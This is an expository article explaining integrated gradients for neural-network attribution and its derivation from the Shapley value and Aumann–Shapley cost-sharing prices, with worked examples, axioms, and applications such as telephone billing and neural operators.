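# Integrated gradients and the Aumann–Shapley value

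## Attribution, the Shapley value and integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining one output of a machine-learning model. It compares the input that produced the output with a reference input, and assigns each input feature a share of the difference between the two outputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method for neural networks, but economists had long known the same formula as the Aumann–Shapley rule for sharing the cost of a joint project. The method is also related to the Shapley value, the best-known rule in game theory for dividing what a group produces together. Many researchers apply the Shapley value itself to models.

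### The attribution problem

Here, a model is a function F that takes a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called features, and returns a single number. The features might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, the numbers that encode the words of a question, or a loan applicant's income and age. Many networks return several scores, one for each kind of object they can recognise, in which case F is one of those scores. Sundararajan and colleagues tried their method on several networks, including one that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. A specialist might want to know which spots in the photograph raised the grade.

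Saying that a feature raised the output requires a comparison. People who blame an event on a cause usually compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause. In attribution, the input x is compared with a second input, the baseline x′, which is often an entirely black picture for images and a list of zeros for text. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, that gives each feature's contribution to the change F(x) − F(x′).

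A different baseline can change the attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take F = x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients credits each feature with 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1, because only the second differs between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, treat this dependence as useful flexibility. For example, attributing a loan refusal to the applicant's age is not much help, and a baseline with the same age gives age zero attribution. Researchers with no obvious baseline can average over many. Expected Gradients, one of the methods reviewed in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), averages over baselines drawn from the data.

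### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in the early 1950s for games with a set N of n players. For every group S of players, a function v gives the amount v(S) that the group can earn by itself. Suppose the players enter a room one at a time, and each takes the amount by which its arrival raises what the group in the room can earn. This amount, called the player's marginal contribution, depends on who is already in the room, so the Shapley value averages it over all n! possible orders of entry.

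The same average has a second form, which runs over groups instead of orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that does not contain player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. Of the n! orders of the players, exactly |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! have the members of S first, then i, then everyone else. The weight is this count divided by n!, which is the chance that the players before i in a uniformly random order are exactly the members of S.

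A model has no natural counterpart to an absent player, because F needs all n numbers before it can return anything. Baseline Shapley fills the gap with the baseline:

v(S) = F(x_S; x′_rest)

The features in S take their actual values and the remaining features take their baseline values. One alternative, used by SHAP, averages the model's output over the data, given the values of the features in S. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can lead to quite different attributions. Baseline Shapley is easier to compare with integrated gradients because both start from F, x and x′.

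For example, let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + x₁², with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3). The output rises from 0 to 10, a difference of 10 to divide between x₁ and x₂. Baseline Shapley uses the output at the four combinations of baseline and input values, which are F(0, 0) = 0, F(2, 0) = 4, F(0, 3) = 0 and F(2, 3) = 6 + 4 = 10. If x₁ switches to its input value first, it adds 4, and x₂ then adds 6. If x₂ switches first, it adds 0, and x₁ then adds 10. Averaging over the two orders gives (4 + 10)/2 = 7 for x₁ and (6 + 0)/2 = 3 for x₂.

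### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients uses rates of change instead of switching features on and off. The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which F changes when xᵢ changes slightly and every other feature stays fixed. The gradient is the list of all n partial derivatives, and neural network training software computes it routinely.

Multiplying each entry of the gradient at x by the value of its feature can assign zero to a feature that changed the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-feature example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0 and the feature receives nothing, although raising it from 0 to 2 moved the output from 0 to 1.

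The remedy is to collect gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. Integrated gradients (IG) does so along a straight line:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Here t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the integral is the average of the partial derivative along the line. In the one-feature example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the feature's attribution is 1, which is the whole change. In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 points are usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral, and they advise users to add points if the attributions do not sum to approximately F(x) − F(x′).

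For F = x₁x₂ + x₁², the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3) consists of the points (2t, 3t). On this line, the partial derivative for x₁ is x₂ + 2x₁ = 3t + 4t = 7t, which averages 7/2. Multiplying by the distance 2 gives x₁ an attribution of 7. The partial derivative for x₂ is x₁ = 2t, which averages 1, and multiplying by the distance 3 gives x₂ an attribution of 3.

Both methods give 7 and 3 because this F is a product of two features plus a term in one feature alone. They don't agree for every function. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example (x₁ + x₂)³, with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1). Integrated gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 for x₁ and 36 for x₂, while baseline Shapley gives them 170 and 46.

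### Routes through a box

The points whose coordinates lie between those of the baseline x′ and the input x form a box with x′ and x at opposite corners. With two features, the box is a rectangle. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal from x′ to x, so all features change together. Baseline Shapley follows the edges, changing one feature at a time, and averages over all n! such paths from x′ to x.

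Other routes are possible too, and each route yields an attribution. A path method picks a path γ with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x and gives feature i the amount

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) × (dγᵢ/dt) dt

The second factor is the speed at which feature i changes at that point of the path. At every moment the contributions of all the features add up to the rate at which F itself is changing, so over the whole path they add up to F(x) − F(x′). This holds for any path on which the derivatives exist almost everywhere. How the total splits is another matter, as the running example shows:

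| Route from (0, 0) to (2, 3) | x₁ receives | x₂ receives |
|---|---|---|
| Along the edges, x₁ first | 4 | 6 |
| Along the edges, x₂ first | 10 | 0 |
| Average of the two edge walks (baseline Shapley) | 7 | 3 |
| Straight line (integrated gradients) | 7 | 3 |
| The curve (2t, 3t²), on which x₂ lags behind | 6 | 4 |

Every path in the table is monotone, meaning that no coordinate reverses direction. A path that took x₁ up to 2.5 and then back down to 2 would not be monotone. Baseline Shapley is an average over paths. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, call such an average an ensemble of path methods when it is determined by a probability distribution over paths that does not depend on the model. Baseline Shapley is the ensemble in which each of the n! edge walks has the same probability.

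### The axioms

Much of the debate over these methods concerns axioms, which are general properties that an attribution method either has or lacks. Nine are relevant here. Unless otherwise stated, the examples use F = x₁x₂ + x₁² with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3).

- *Completeness*, or efficiency in the language of economics: the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). Here 7 + 3 = 10.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions. One network might compute x₁x₂ + x₁² and another x₁(x₁ + x₂), and the answer has to be the same for both.
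- *Dummy*, which Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity(b): a feature on which the function does not depend receives zero. If the model also took in a third number x₃ that had no effect on the output, x₃ would receive 0.
- *Linearity*: the attributions of a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. By either method x₁x₂ alone gives (3, 3) and x₁² alone gives (4, 0), and together they make (7, 3).
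- *Symmetry preservation*: interchangeable features with equal input values and equal baseline values receive equal attributions. For the model x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2), each feature receives 2 of the 4 units.
- *Affine scale invariance*: a change in a feature's units or zero point leaves the attributions as they were. A temperature reading earns the same share in Celsius as in Fahrenheit, provided the model and the baseline change to match.
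- *Non-decreasing positivity*: if the function never falls as features move from baseline to input, no attribution is negative. F never falls on the way from (0, 0) to (2, 3), so a split into 11 and −1 would break this axiom even though it adds up to 10.
- *Proportionality*: if the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the shares are proportional to the feature values. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) the shares have to stand in the ratio 5 to 1, as 180 and 36 do.
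- *Demand monotonicity*: if the function is non-decreasing in a feature, a higher value of that feature never lowers its attribution. When the input moves from (2, 3) to (3, 3), the share of x₁ must not drop below 7. By both methods it rises to 13.5.

### Which route to take

Shapley proved that, for games with a finite number of players, only his value satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity together. When features vary continuously, infinitely many attribution methods satisfy the corresponding four axioms, as Sundararajan and Najmi note, so anyone who prefers one method needs further reasons.

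Sundararajan and colleagues favour the straight path. They call it the simplest path one can define mathematically and argue that, unlike other single paths, it preserves symmetry.

The average over orderings also has defenders, including Sundararajan. He and Najmi gave baseline Shapley its own axioms, in which demand monotonicity replaces the proportionality axiom used for integrated gradients. Baseline Shapley also doesn't require gradients, so it applies to models whose output changes in jumps, such as collections of decision trees.

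Other researchers keep the path integral but choose the path to suit the model or the data. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes many of these methods. At each step, Guided Integrated Gradients moves the features whose gradients are currently small, so its path depends on the model. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Several other methods use a second, generative model to keep the intermediate points close to the network's training data.

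## From games with a continuum of players to neural networks

The straight path appeared in game theory before it was used on neural networks. In their 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, Shapley and Robert Aumann showed how to divide a group's earnings among infinitely many members by integrating along a diagonal line. Economists later used this method to set prices.

### Games in which no player matters alone

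Many economic situations involve large numbers of participants, each too small to make a difference alone. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, gives the example of a company with a few major shareholders and an "ocean" of minor ones. A minor shareholder's vote hardly ever changes a result, although the minor shareholders may well decide it together. Game theorists model these small participants as a continuum, with one player for every point on the line from 0 to 1.

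A coalition is then a set of points, and v(S) is still the amount that coalition S can earn by itself. A measure μ gives each coalition a size, and the sizes of coalitions with no players in common add up. If μ is length, for example, the players between 0.2 and 0.5 have size 0.3. An atom is a single player with positive size. A non-atomic measure has no atoms, so every player in a non-atomic game has size zero.

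Aumann and Shapley assigned amounts to coalitions, because it makes little sense to ask what a single player in a continuum should receive. Their value φ turns a game v into a division φv of the total, and φv(S) is what the members of S receive together. The weight of a metal rod works the same way, since every stretch of the rod weighs something even though no single point does.

Aumann and Shapley asked for four properties:

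- *Efficiency*: all the players together receive exactly what they can earn together.
- *Linearity*: the value of a weighted sum of games is the same weighted sum of their values.
- *Symmetry*: if players trade roles in the game, they trade payments too.
- *Positivity*: if extra members never lower what a coalition earns, no coalition receives a negative amount.

Positivity stands where Shapley's list for finite games has the dummy axiom. No φ has all four properties on every game with a continuum of players, so the theory looks for classes of games on which exactly one φ does. One of these classes has the name pNA. Its building blocks are games of the form μ(S)ᵏ, where μ is a non-atomic measure with total size 1 and k is a whole number. The class contains all weighted sums of these games, and all games that such sums approximate closely enough. In particular it contains every game

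v(S) = f(μ₁(S), …, μₙ(S))

in which f(0, …, 0) = 0 and f is continuously differentiable, meaning that its partial derivatives exist and change without jumps. The n measures often describe n types of player, and μᵢ(S) is then the fraction of type i that belongs to S.

Here is a sketch of the proof that pNA has only one value. For the game v(S) = μ(S)³, there are many ways to rearrange the players that keep the size of every coalition the same. These rearrangements don't change the game, so by symmetry they don't change the payments either. Only multiples of μ are unchanged by all such rearrangements, and efficiency fixes the multiple at 1, because all the players together earn 1³ = 1. Everyone therefore receives payment in proportion to size, and the same holds for every other power of μ. Linearity extends the result to weighted sums of these powers. Positivity extends it to the remaining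 games, since it guarantees that two games that are nearly the same have nearly the same value.

### Why the diagonal appears

For games of the form f(μ₁, …, μₙ), the unique value is

φv(S) = ∫₀¹ [ μ₁(S) f₁(t, …, t) + … + μₙ(S) fₙ(t, …, t) ] dt

where fᵢ is the partial derivative of f in its i-th argument. Neyman calls this the diagonal formula, because it uses the derivatives of f only at points whose coordinates are all equal. Suppose that type i has a total mass of xᵢ instead of 1, and that a coalition's earnings are a function F of the masses it contains. The diagonal then runs from zero to x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and type i as a whole receives its mass times the average of its partial derivative along that line:

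xᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (t x) dt

This is integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros.

Although none of the four axioms involves a path, the diagonal arises when many small players arrive in a random order. Suppose first that there are finitely many players, and that each picks an arrival time at random between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Every order of arrival is then equally likely, so a player's average marginal contribution is its Shapley value.

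By time t, each player has arrived with probability t. If a type consists of m equal players, the fraction of them in the room at time t is t on average, with a variance of t(1 − t)/m. At t = 1/2, that fraction typically differs from one half by about 5 percentage points with 100 players and about half a point with 10,000. The same is true of every type, so the players in the room at any time are close to a scaled-down copy of the whole population. A player of type i who arrives at time t therefore adds roughly its own size times fᵢ(t, …, t), and averaging over the arrival time gives the integral.

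Kannai (1966), in *Values of games with a continuum of players*, had already defined a value for certain games as the limit of the values of finite games. Neyman states a precise version for continuously differentiable f. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if every player is smaller than δ, each player's Shapley value differs from its diagonal integral by at most ε times the player's size. So the formula is also a practical approximation for large finite games.

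The value therefore does not depend on how the game behaves far from the diagonal. If two games in pNA agree on every coalition that contains nearly the same fraction of each type, they have the same value. Similarly, a network could give absurd outputs whenever one feature has its actual value and the others are at the baseline, and this would not affect integrated gradients. Baseline Shapley, by contrast, uses only the model's outputs at the corners of the box, so it does not depend on the model's behavior in the interior.

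### Cutting features into pieces

Sundararajan and Najmi use the same limit to connect baseline Shapley and integrated gradients. They divide each feature's change from baseline to input into m equal steps, treat each step as a separate player, and compute its Shapley value. A feature's attribution is the sum of its steps' Shapley values. With m = 1, this is baseline Shapley. As m grows, the random walks from baseline to input get closer to the straight line between them, and for a smooth F the attributions approach integrated gradients.

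For F = x₁²x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), the output rises from 0 to 12. With m = 1, the output stays at 0 until both features have switched, so the feature that switches last receives all 12, and each gets 6 on average over the two orders. Integrated gradients instead follows the line (2t, 3t), where the partial derivative for x₁ is 2x₁x₂ = 12t². This averages 4 from t = 0 to t = 1, so x₁ receives 2 × 4 = 8 and x₂ receives the other 4.

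With m = 2, x₁ rises in two steps of 1 and x₂ in two steps of 1.5. The four steps have 24 possible orders, but the two steps of one feature are interchangeable, which leaves six equally likely patterns:

| Order of the steps | F after each step | x₁ receives | x₂ receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₁, x₂, x₂ | 0, 0, 6, 12 | 0 | 12 |
| x₁, x₂, x₁, x₂ | 0, 1.5, 6, 12 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| x₁, x₂, x₂, x₁ | 0, 1.5, 3, 12 | 9 | 3 |
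| x₂, x₁, x₁, x₂ | 0, 1.5, 6, 12 | 6 | 6 |
| x₂, x₁, x₂, x₁ | 0, 1.5, 3, 12 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| x₂, x₂, x₁, x₁ | 0, 0, 3, 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | | 7 | 5 |

Baseline Shapley averages the top and bottom orders, which follow the edges of the rectangle. The other four pass through its middle, and including them raises the share of x₁ from 6 to 7.

For general m it is easier to start with x₂. Each of its steps has size 3/m and adds 3/m times the current value of x₁². If the step arrives at time t, x₁ has by then reached 2 times the fraction of its own steps that have arrived. That fraction has average t and variance t(1 − t)/m, and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. So the average of x₁² at time t is 4 × [t² + t(1 − t)/m]. Averaging over t turns the bracket into 1/3 + 1/(6m), and the m steps of x₂ together receive

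3 × 4 × [1/3 + 1/(6m)] = 4 + 2/m

This leaves 8 − 2/m for x₁, which is 6 for m = 1, 7 for m = 2, 7.8 for m = 10 and 7.98 for m = 100. The gap of 2/m comes entirely from the variance, so it measures how much the walks still deviate from the diagonal.

Economists use the finite version in its own right when goods come in whole units. In *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method* (2005), each unit of each good is a player, and customers pay for the units they order. *Aumann-Shapley Pricing* characterises this method by additivity, the dummy axiom and the property that customers never gain by merging or splitting their orders.

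The Shapley value lacks the third property when the players are the customers. Suppose F is the cost of producing two goods, two customers each order one unit of the first good, and a third customer orders three units of the second. The Shapley value charges the first two customers 7 between them, but only 6 if they order as a single customer. When each unit is a player, the first two customers pay 7 either way. Attribution has a similar problem, because a coloured pixel can be treated as one feature or three. Baseline Shapley can give the pixel a different total depending on that choice, while integrated gradients gives it the same total.

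### Setting telephone rates

Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978), in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, applied the theory to an organisation that buys telephone service in bulk and has to recover the money from many small users. They wanted rates that were fair and covered all costs. They described the problem as a non-atomic game, used its value to set the rates, and worked through a real case in detail. Cornell University, where all three worked, adopted the method for its internal telephone bills, according to Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*.

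The players in this game are units of service rather than people. Let a = (a₁, …, aₙ) be the quantities that users consume and F(a) the cost of providing them. Every tiny unit of each service is a player, and a coalition's worth is the cost of providing only the units it contains. The value then measures the effect of each unit on the total cost, and that becomes the unit's price:

pᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (t a) dt

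In economics, ∂F/∂xᵢ is the marginal cost of service i, the extra cost of slightly more of it. Samet and Tauman interpret the integral as describing production that grows from zero to a, with the services always in the same proportions. Each small addition is charged at the marginal cost at that point, and the price pᵢ is the average of these charges per unit. The total charge for service i is aᵢpᵢ, which is its integrated gradients attribution. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) proposed the same prices for sharing the cost of transporting cargo to several destinations.

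The justification so far depends on a game among imaginary units of telephone service, which users of the telephone might not find compelling. In 1982 two pairs of researchers independently showed that the game is unnecessary. Billera and Heath (1982), in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, proved that exactly one procedure for allocating costs has four desirable properties. Mirman and Tauman, in *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices*, derived the prices from axioms about cost functions and quantities alone. Samet and Tauman restate the result with five axioms:

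- *Cost sharing*: the prices times the quantities add up to the total cost.
- *Additivity*: if the cost is the sum of two parts, such as labour and materials, each price is the sum of the prices for the two parts.
- *Rescaling*: prices do not depend on the units of measurement, so the price per tonne is 1,000 times the price per kilogram.
- *Consistency*: if the cost depends only on the total quantity of several goods, they all have the price that a single good produced in that total quantity would have. A red car and a blue car that cost the same to make have the same price.
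- *Positivity*: if producing more never lowers the cost, no price is negative.

Only the Aumann–Shapley prices satisfy all five on the class of continuously differentiable cost functions with no fixed cost (F(0) = 0). This class excludes cost functions with kinks, which are common in practice.

### Average costs

The five axioms are easier to judge when one sees how much they rely on average cost. With a single good, a producer who makes a units at a cost of F(a) and wants to recover exactly that amount has to charge F(a)/a per unit. With several goods and a joint cost, no part of the cost belongs to one good alone, so no good has an average cost of its own. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, describes the Aumann–Shapley prices as the natural extension of average-cost prices to this case.

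The extension proceeds in stages. Consistency covers costs that depend on a plain total, such as (x₁ + x₂)³, and every unit pays the average cost. Rescaling adds weighted totals. If the cost is (2x₁ + x₂)³, a unit of the first good counts as two units of the second and pays twice as much. Additivity then covers every cost function that is a sum or difference of such terms, and this includes all polynomials with no constant term. The function from the splitting example is one of them:

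x₁²x₂ = [ (2x₁ + x₂)³ − 2(x₁ + x₂)³ − 6x₁³ + x₂³ ] / 6

At the quantities (2, 3), the four terms in the bracket divide as follows:

| Term | Its amount at (2, 3) | Good 1 pays | Good 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2x₁ + x₂)³ | 343, for a total of 4 + 3 | 196 | 147 |
| −2(x₁ + x₂)³ | −250, for a total of 2 + 3 | −100 | −150 |
| −6x₁³ | −48 | −48 | 0 |
| x₂³ | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Sum, divided by 6 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

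This again gives 8 and 4, without using derivatives, a path or random orders. Samet and Tauman's proof follows similar steps, and uses positivity to extend the result from polynomials to all other continuously differentiable functions. So anyone who accepts average-cost pricing for one good, and accepts these axioms for extending it, must also accept the straight line. This probably explains much of the method's appeal to economists. *Applied cost allocation* describes the method as well known, and designed for regulating monopolies that sell several products and for accounting inside organisations.

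Samet and Tauman also examined what remains if prices need not recover the cost. Without the cost-sharing axiom, the other four allow any prices of the form

pᵢ = ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ (t a) dw(t)

where w can put its weight anywhere on the line from 0 to a, so long as it is the same for every cost function and every good. Spreading a total weight of 1 evenly gives the Aumann–Shapley prices. Putting all of it at the end point gives marginal-cost prices, which charge every unit the cost of the last one. For x₁²x₂ at (2, 3), the marginal costs are 12 and 4. The goods would then pay 2 × 12 = 24 and 3 × 4 = 12, or 36 in total for something that costs 12.

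Multiplying the gradient at the input by the feature values gives the same numbers. This simple attribution method breaks down when a function levels off. Within this family, only the requirement that the shares add up separates it from integrated gradients.

### From costs to model outputs

The translation to machine learning replaces the quantity of a good with the value of a feature, and the cost with the model's output:

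| Sharing a cost | Explaining a model |
|---|---|
| Quantity demanded, aᵢ | Feature value, xᵢ |
| Zero demand | Baseline, x′ |
| Total cost, F(a) | Change in output, F(x) − F(x′) |
| Price of good i | Average partial derivative along the line |
| Price times quantity | Attribution |
| Cost sharing | Completeness |
| Additivity | Linearity |
| Rescaling | Affine scale invariance |
| Consistency | Proportionality |
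| Positivity | Non-decreasing positivity |

Some of the axioms match only loosely. For example, affine scale invariance also covers a change of zero point, which has no use in pricing because zero demand means the same thing in any unit.

More importantly, neural networks need not meet the conditions of a cost-sharing problem, which Sundararajan and Najmi define as an attribution problem in which the baseline is zero, no feature value is negative and the function never falls when a feature rises. A baseline set to the average of a data set, for example, is usually not zero, and some features of the input may lie below their baseline values. Outputs can also fall as features rise, so attributions can be negative. Take F = x₁ − x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output is 0 at both points. Integrated gradients gives 1/2 to x₁, which raises the output along the path between them,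 and −1/2 to x₂, which lowers it.

Sundararajan and Najmi showed that any method with linearity and affine scale invariance can bridge this gap, as long as the model's derivatives are bounded. They first shift every feature so that its baseline is zero, and reverse the sign of any feature that lies below its baseline. By affine scale invariance, this doesn't change the attributions. They then add a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases in any feature, compute the attributions, and subtract those of the linear function. For F = x₁ − x₁x₂, adding x₁ + x₂ is enough. The sum, 2x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, never decreases in either feature between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and its attributions are 3/2 and 1/2. Subtracting 1 from each recovers F's attributions, 1/2 and −1/2.

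They used this reduction to carry over uniqueness theorems from economics. But Lundstrom and colleagues later found that differences between the two classes of functions undermine several claims that integrated gradients is unique.

Demand also complicates pricing, because prices are calculated from the quantities customers buy, and customers may buy less when a price rises. Mirman and Tauman proved that, for a general class of cost functions, prices exist at which customers demand exactly the quantities used to calculate them. A model's input does not change in response to its attribution, so attribution needs only one calculation.

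### Inputs that are functions

To get a continuum of players from a model with n features, we have to imagine each feature cut into infinitely many pieces. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to neural operators, where the players really do form a continuum. Neural operators are networks that turn one function into another. For example, one might take the temperature at every point of a metal rod and predict the temperature at every point a minute later. In practice the network receives the input on a grid, but the same network can work with 128 grid points or 1,024.

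Ordinary Shapley values depend on the grid whose points are the players. On a rod, halving the spacing doubles the number of players, and when the points differ in position between examples, it isn't clear how to compare their attributions. Stiller and colleagues instead make every point in space a player, so a coalition is a region.

To define the game, let ū be the baseline function, u the actual input and h = u − ū the difference between them. The worth of a region S should be the change in the prediction at a chosen point when the input takes its actual values in S only. Switching abruptly at the edge of S would produce an input with jumps, which their theory does not allow. They therefore cover the space with smooth, overlapping masks η₁, …, ηₘ that add up to 1 everywhere, and turn on each mask to the extent that it lies in S:

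v(S) = F(ū + μ₁(S) η₁h + … + μₘ(S) ηₘh) − F(ū)

Here F is the prediction at the chosen point, and μᵢ(S) is the fraction of mask i that falls inside S. Each μᵢ is a non-atomic measure, so v has the form f(μ₁, …, μₘ). If F is continuously differentiable, v belongs to pNA and the diagonal formula applies. The researchers proved that the Fourier neural operator, a common design, meets this condition when its components are smooth. On the diagonal, every mask is on to the same degree t, and the input is ū + th. The path is a straight line from one function to another, so the attributions are integrated gradients for functions.

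The result is a density over space, and integrating it over any region gives that region's attribution. Stiller and colleagues used games on grids of several sizes to train a second network, OperatorSHAP, to produce this density. In an example based on Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, they compared the density with ordinary Shapley values on 32 and 128 grid points. After scaling for the number of points, the Shapley values were closer to the density on the finer grid, as expected from the splitting argument. The limit theorem covers only one fixed set of masks, but the researchers use a new set for each grid size because that works best in practice.

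In a simulation of shallow water, the methods differed considerably on a coarse grid. With 64 cells, integrated gradients had a median correlation of 0.73 with a careful estimate of the Shapley values, while OperatorSHAP reached 0.996. With 256 cells, the correlations were 0.92 for integrated gradients and 0.96 for OperatorSHAP. Integrated gradients did no better with 1,024 cells, at 0.90, perhaps because the Shapley estimate itself becomes less precise with so many players. On most of the other problems, integrated gradients performed about as well as OperatorSHAP. Stiller and colleagues explain that the regions in these problems contribute almost independently of one another, so the methods give similar results.

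OperatorSHAP needs no gradients of the model, so it still works when the researchers replace the prediction with a yes-or-no outcome, for which integrated gradients returns zero everywhere. It also produces each explanation faster than standard methods of estimating Shapley values, but training takes so long that it saves time overall only after somewhere between 11,000 and 370,000 explanations.

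For a few equations the correct density is known exactly, so OperatorSHAP can be tested without estimating Shapley values. For the heat equation, this density is a bump around the point of the prediction, multiplied by the starting temperature, and OperatorSHAP reproduced it. The advection equation describes a substance carried along by a steady current, so all of the attribution belongs to the single upstream point where the substance started. OperatorSHAP marked that point, but its largest spike was at the location of the prediction. The researchers traced this spike to the neural operator under study, which has connections that pass the input at each point straight to the output. The attribution thus showed that the network was using a value that has no influence in the physical system.

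## The case for the straight path

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that would settle which attribution method is right. One common test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the network's score falls. But the score may fall because the network was not trained on such pictures. Another test measures how much of the attribution lies inside a box drawn by hand around the object. But networks also use the surroundings, and in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, part of the attribution went to the leaf. A poor result in these tests could come from the altered data, the network or the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore asked which properties an attribution should have, and looked for a method that has them.

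### Accounting for the whole change

One such property is what Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity(a): if the baseline and the input differ in only one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature must have a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient lacks this property. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, it gives x zero attribution, even though the output has changed from its baseline value. They also found the problem in practice, for example in a photograph of a fireboat, where the gradient picked out irrelevant features.

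Gradients can also greatly overstate a feature's contribution. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of ReLU(x − 10), which is zero up to x = 10 and then rises with slope 1. At x = 10.1 the output is only 0.1, but the gradient times the feature's value is 10.1. Integrated gradients with baseline 0 gives 0.1, because the slope is 1 only on the last 0.1 of the path from 0 to 10.1.

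In both examples, integrated gradients returns exactly the change in the output. Completeness guarantees this for every model with the necessary derivatives, and the proof works for any path γ from x′ to x. Let g(t) = F(γ(t)) be the output at time t. By the chain rule,

g′(t) = Σ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) × (dγᵢ/dt)

where the sum runs over all features. Now integrate both sides from t = 0 to t = 1. The left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), and the right side becomes the sum of the attributions Aᵢ. Mathematicians call this result the fundamental theorem for line integrals. On the straight line, dγᵢ/dt is the constant xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the attributions are those of integrated gradients. Networks made of ReLUs have kinks, where some derivatives do not exist. If the path crosses only finitely many of them, the proof applies to each stretch in between, and the stretches add up because F is continuous.

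Completeness fixes the total of the attributions, which sensitivity(a) does not. If changing one feature raised the output by 1, sensitivity(a) would allow an attribution of 50 or −3. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the size matters when people use the score as a quantity, such as an insurance premium, and not only to pick the top label. But completeness doesn't determine how to divide the total between two features that both changed, so it isn't by itself a reason to prefer the straight path over any other.

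Sundararajan and colleagues also stated that completeness implies sensitivity(a). In 2022 Lundstrom and colleagues pointed out that this is true for monotone paths but not in general. On a monotone path, a feature that ends where it started never moves, so it receives nothing and the whole change goes to the feature that differs. An example of a path where this fails is (0, 0) → (0, 1) → (1, 1) → (1, 0), for F = x₁ − x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The output stays at 0 on the first two legs and rises to 1 on the third, where only x₂ moves. So x₂ receives 1 and x₁ receives 0, although x₁ is the only feature that differs.

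### The same function, the same attribution

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje proposed DeepLIFT, which also handles flat regions and satisfies completeness. It runs the network once on the baseline and once on the input. For each ReLU, it then divides the change in the unit's output by the change in the unit's input, and uses this ratio, called the multiplier, in place of the derivative. DeepLIFT combines multipliers from layer to layer in the same way as derivatives, as *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also passes such finite differences backwards through the network.

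Sundararajan and colleagues objected that these methods violate implementation invariance. The chain rule ensures that derivatives, multiplied and added from layer to layer, give the gradient of the whole function, however the layers are arranged. Finite differences have no such guarantee. The inequality with which Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this is mistaken as written, because the intermediate differences cancel when a single quantity passes through a single chain of units. But the problem is real when a network combines several inputs, as in their example of two networks:

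- Network A computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).
- Network B computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The two networks have the same output for every input. The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1). Along the straight line (3t, t), it is ReLU(2t − 1), which is zero for the first half. In the second half, the partial derivatives are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Integrated gradients therefore gives 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 to x₁ and −1/2 to x₂ for both networks.

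DeepLIFT gives the same answer for network A. The input of the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2, and the features receive 1.5 and −0.5. In network B, the input of the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1. The inner ReLU(x₁ − 1) rises from 0 to 2, and the features receive 2 and −1. The networks get different answers because DeepLIFT computes one overall slope for each unit and then multiplies these slopes, whereas integrated gradients multiplies the units' slopes at each point of the path and then averages the products.

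Many settings of a network's parameters can produce the same function. Where training starts may determine which setting it reaches, and Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attributions should not depend on which one it is.

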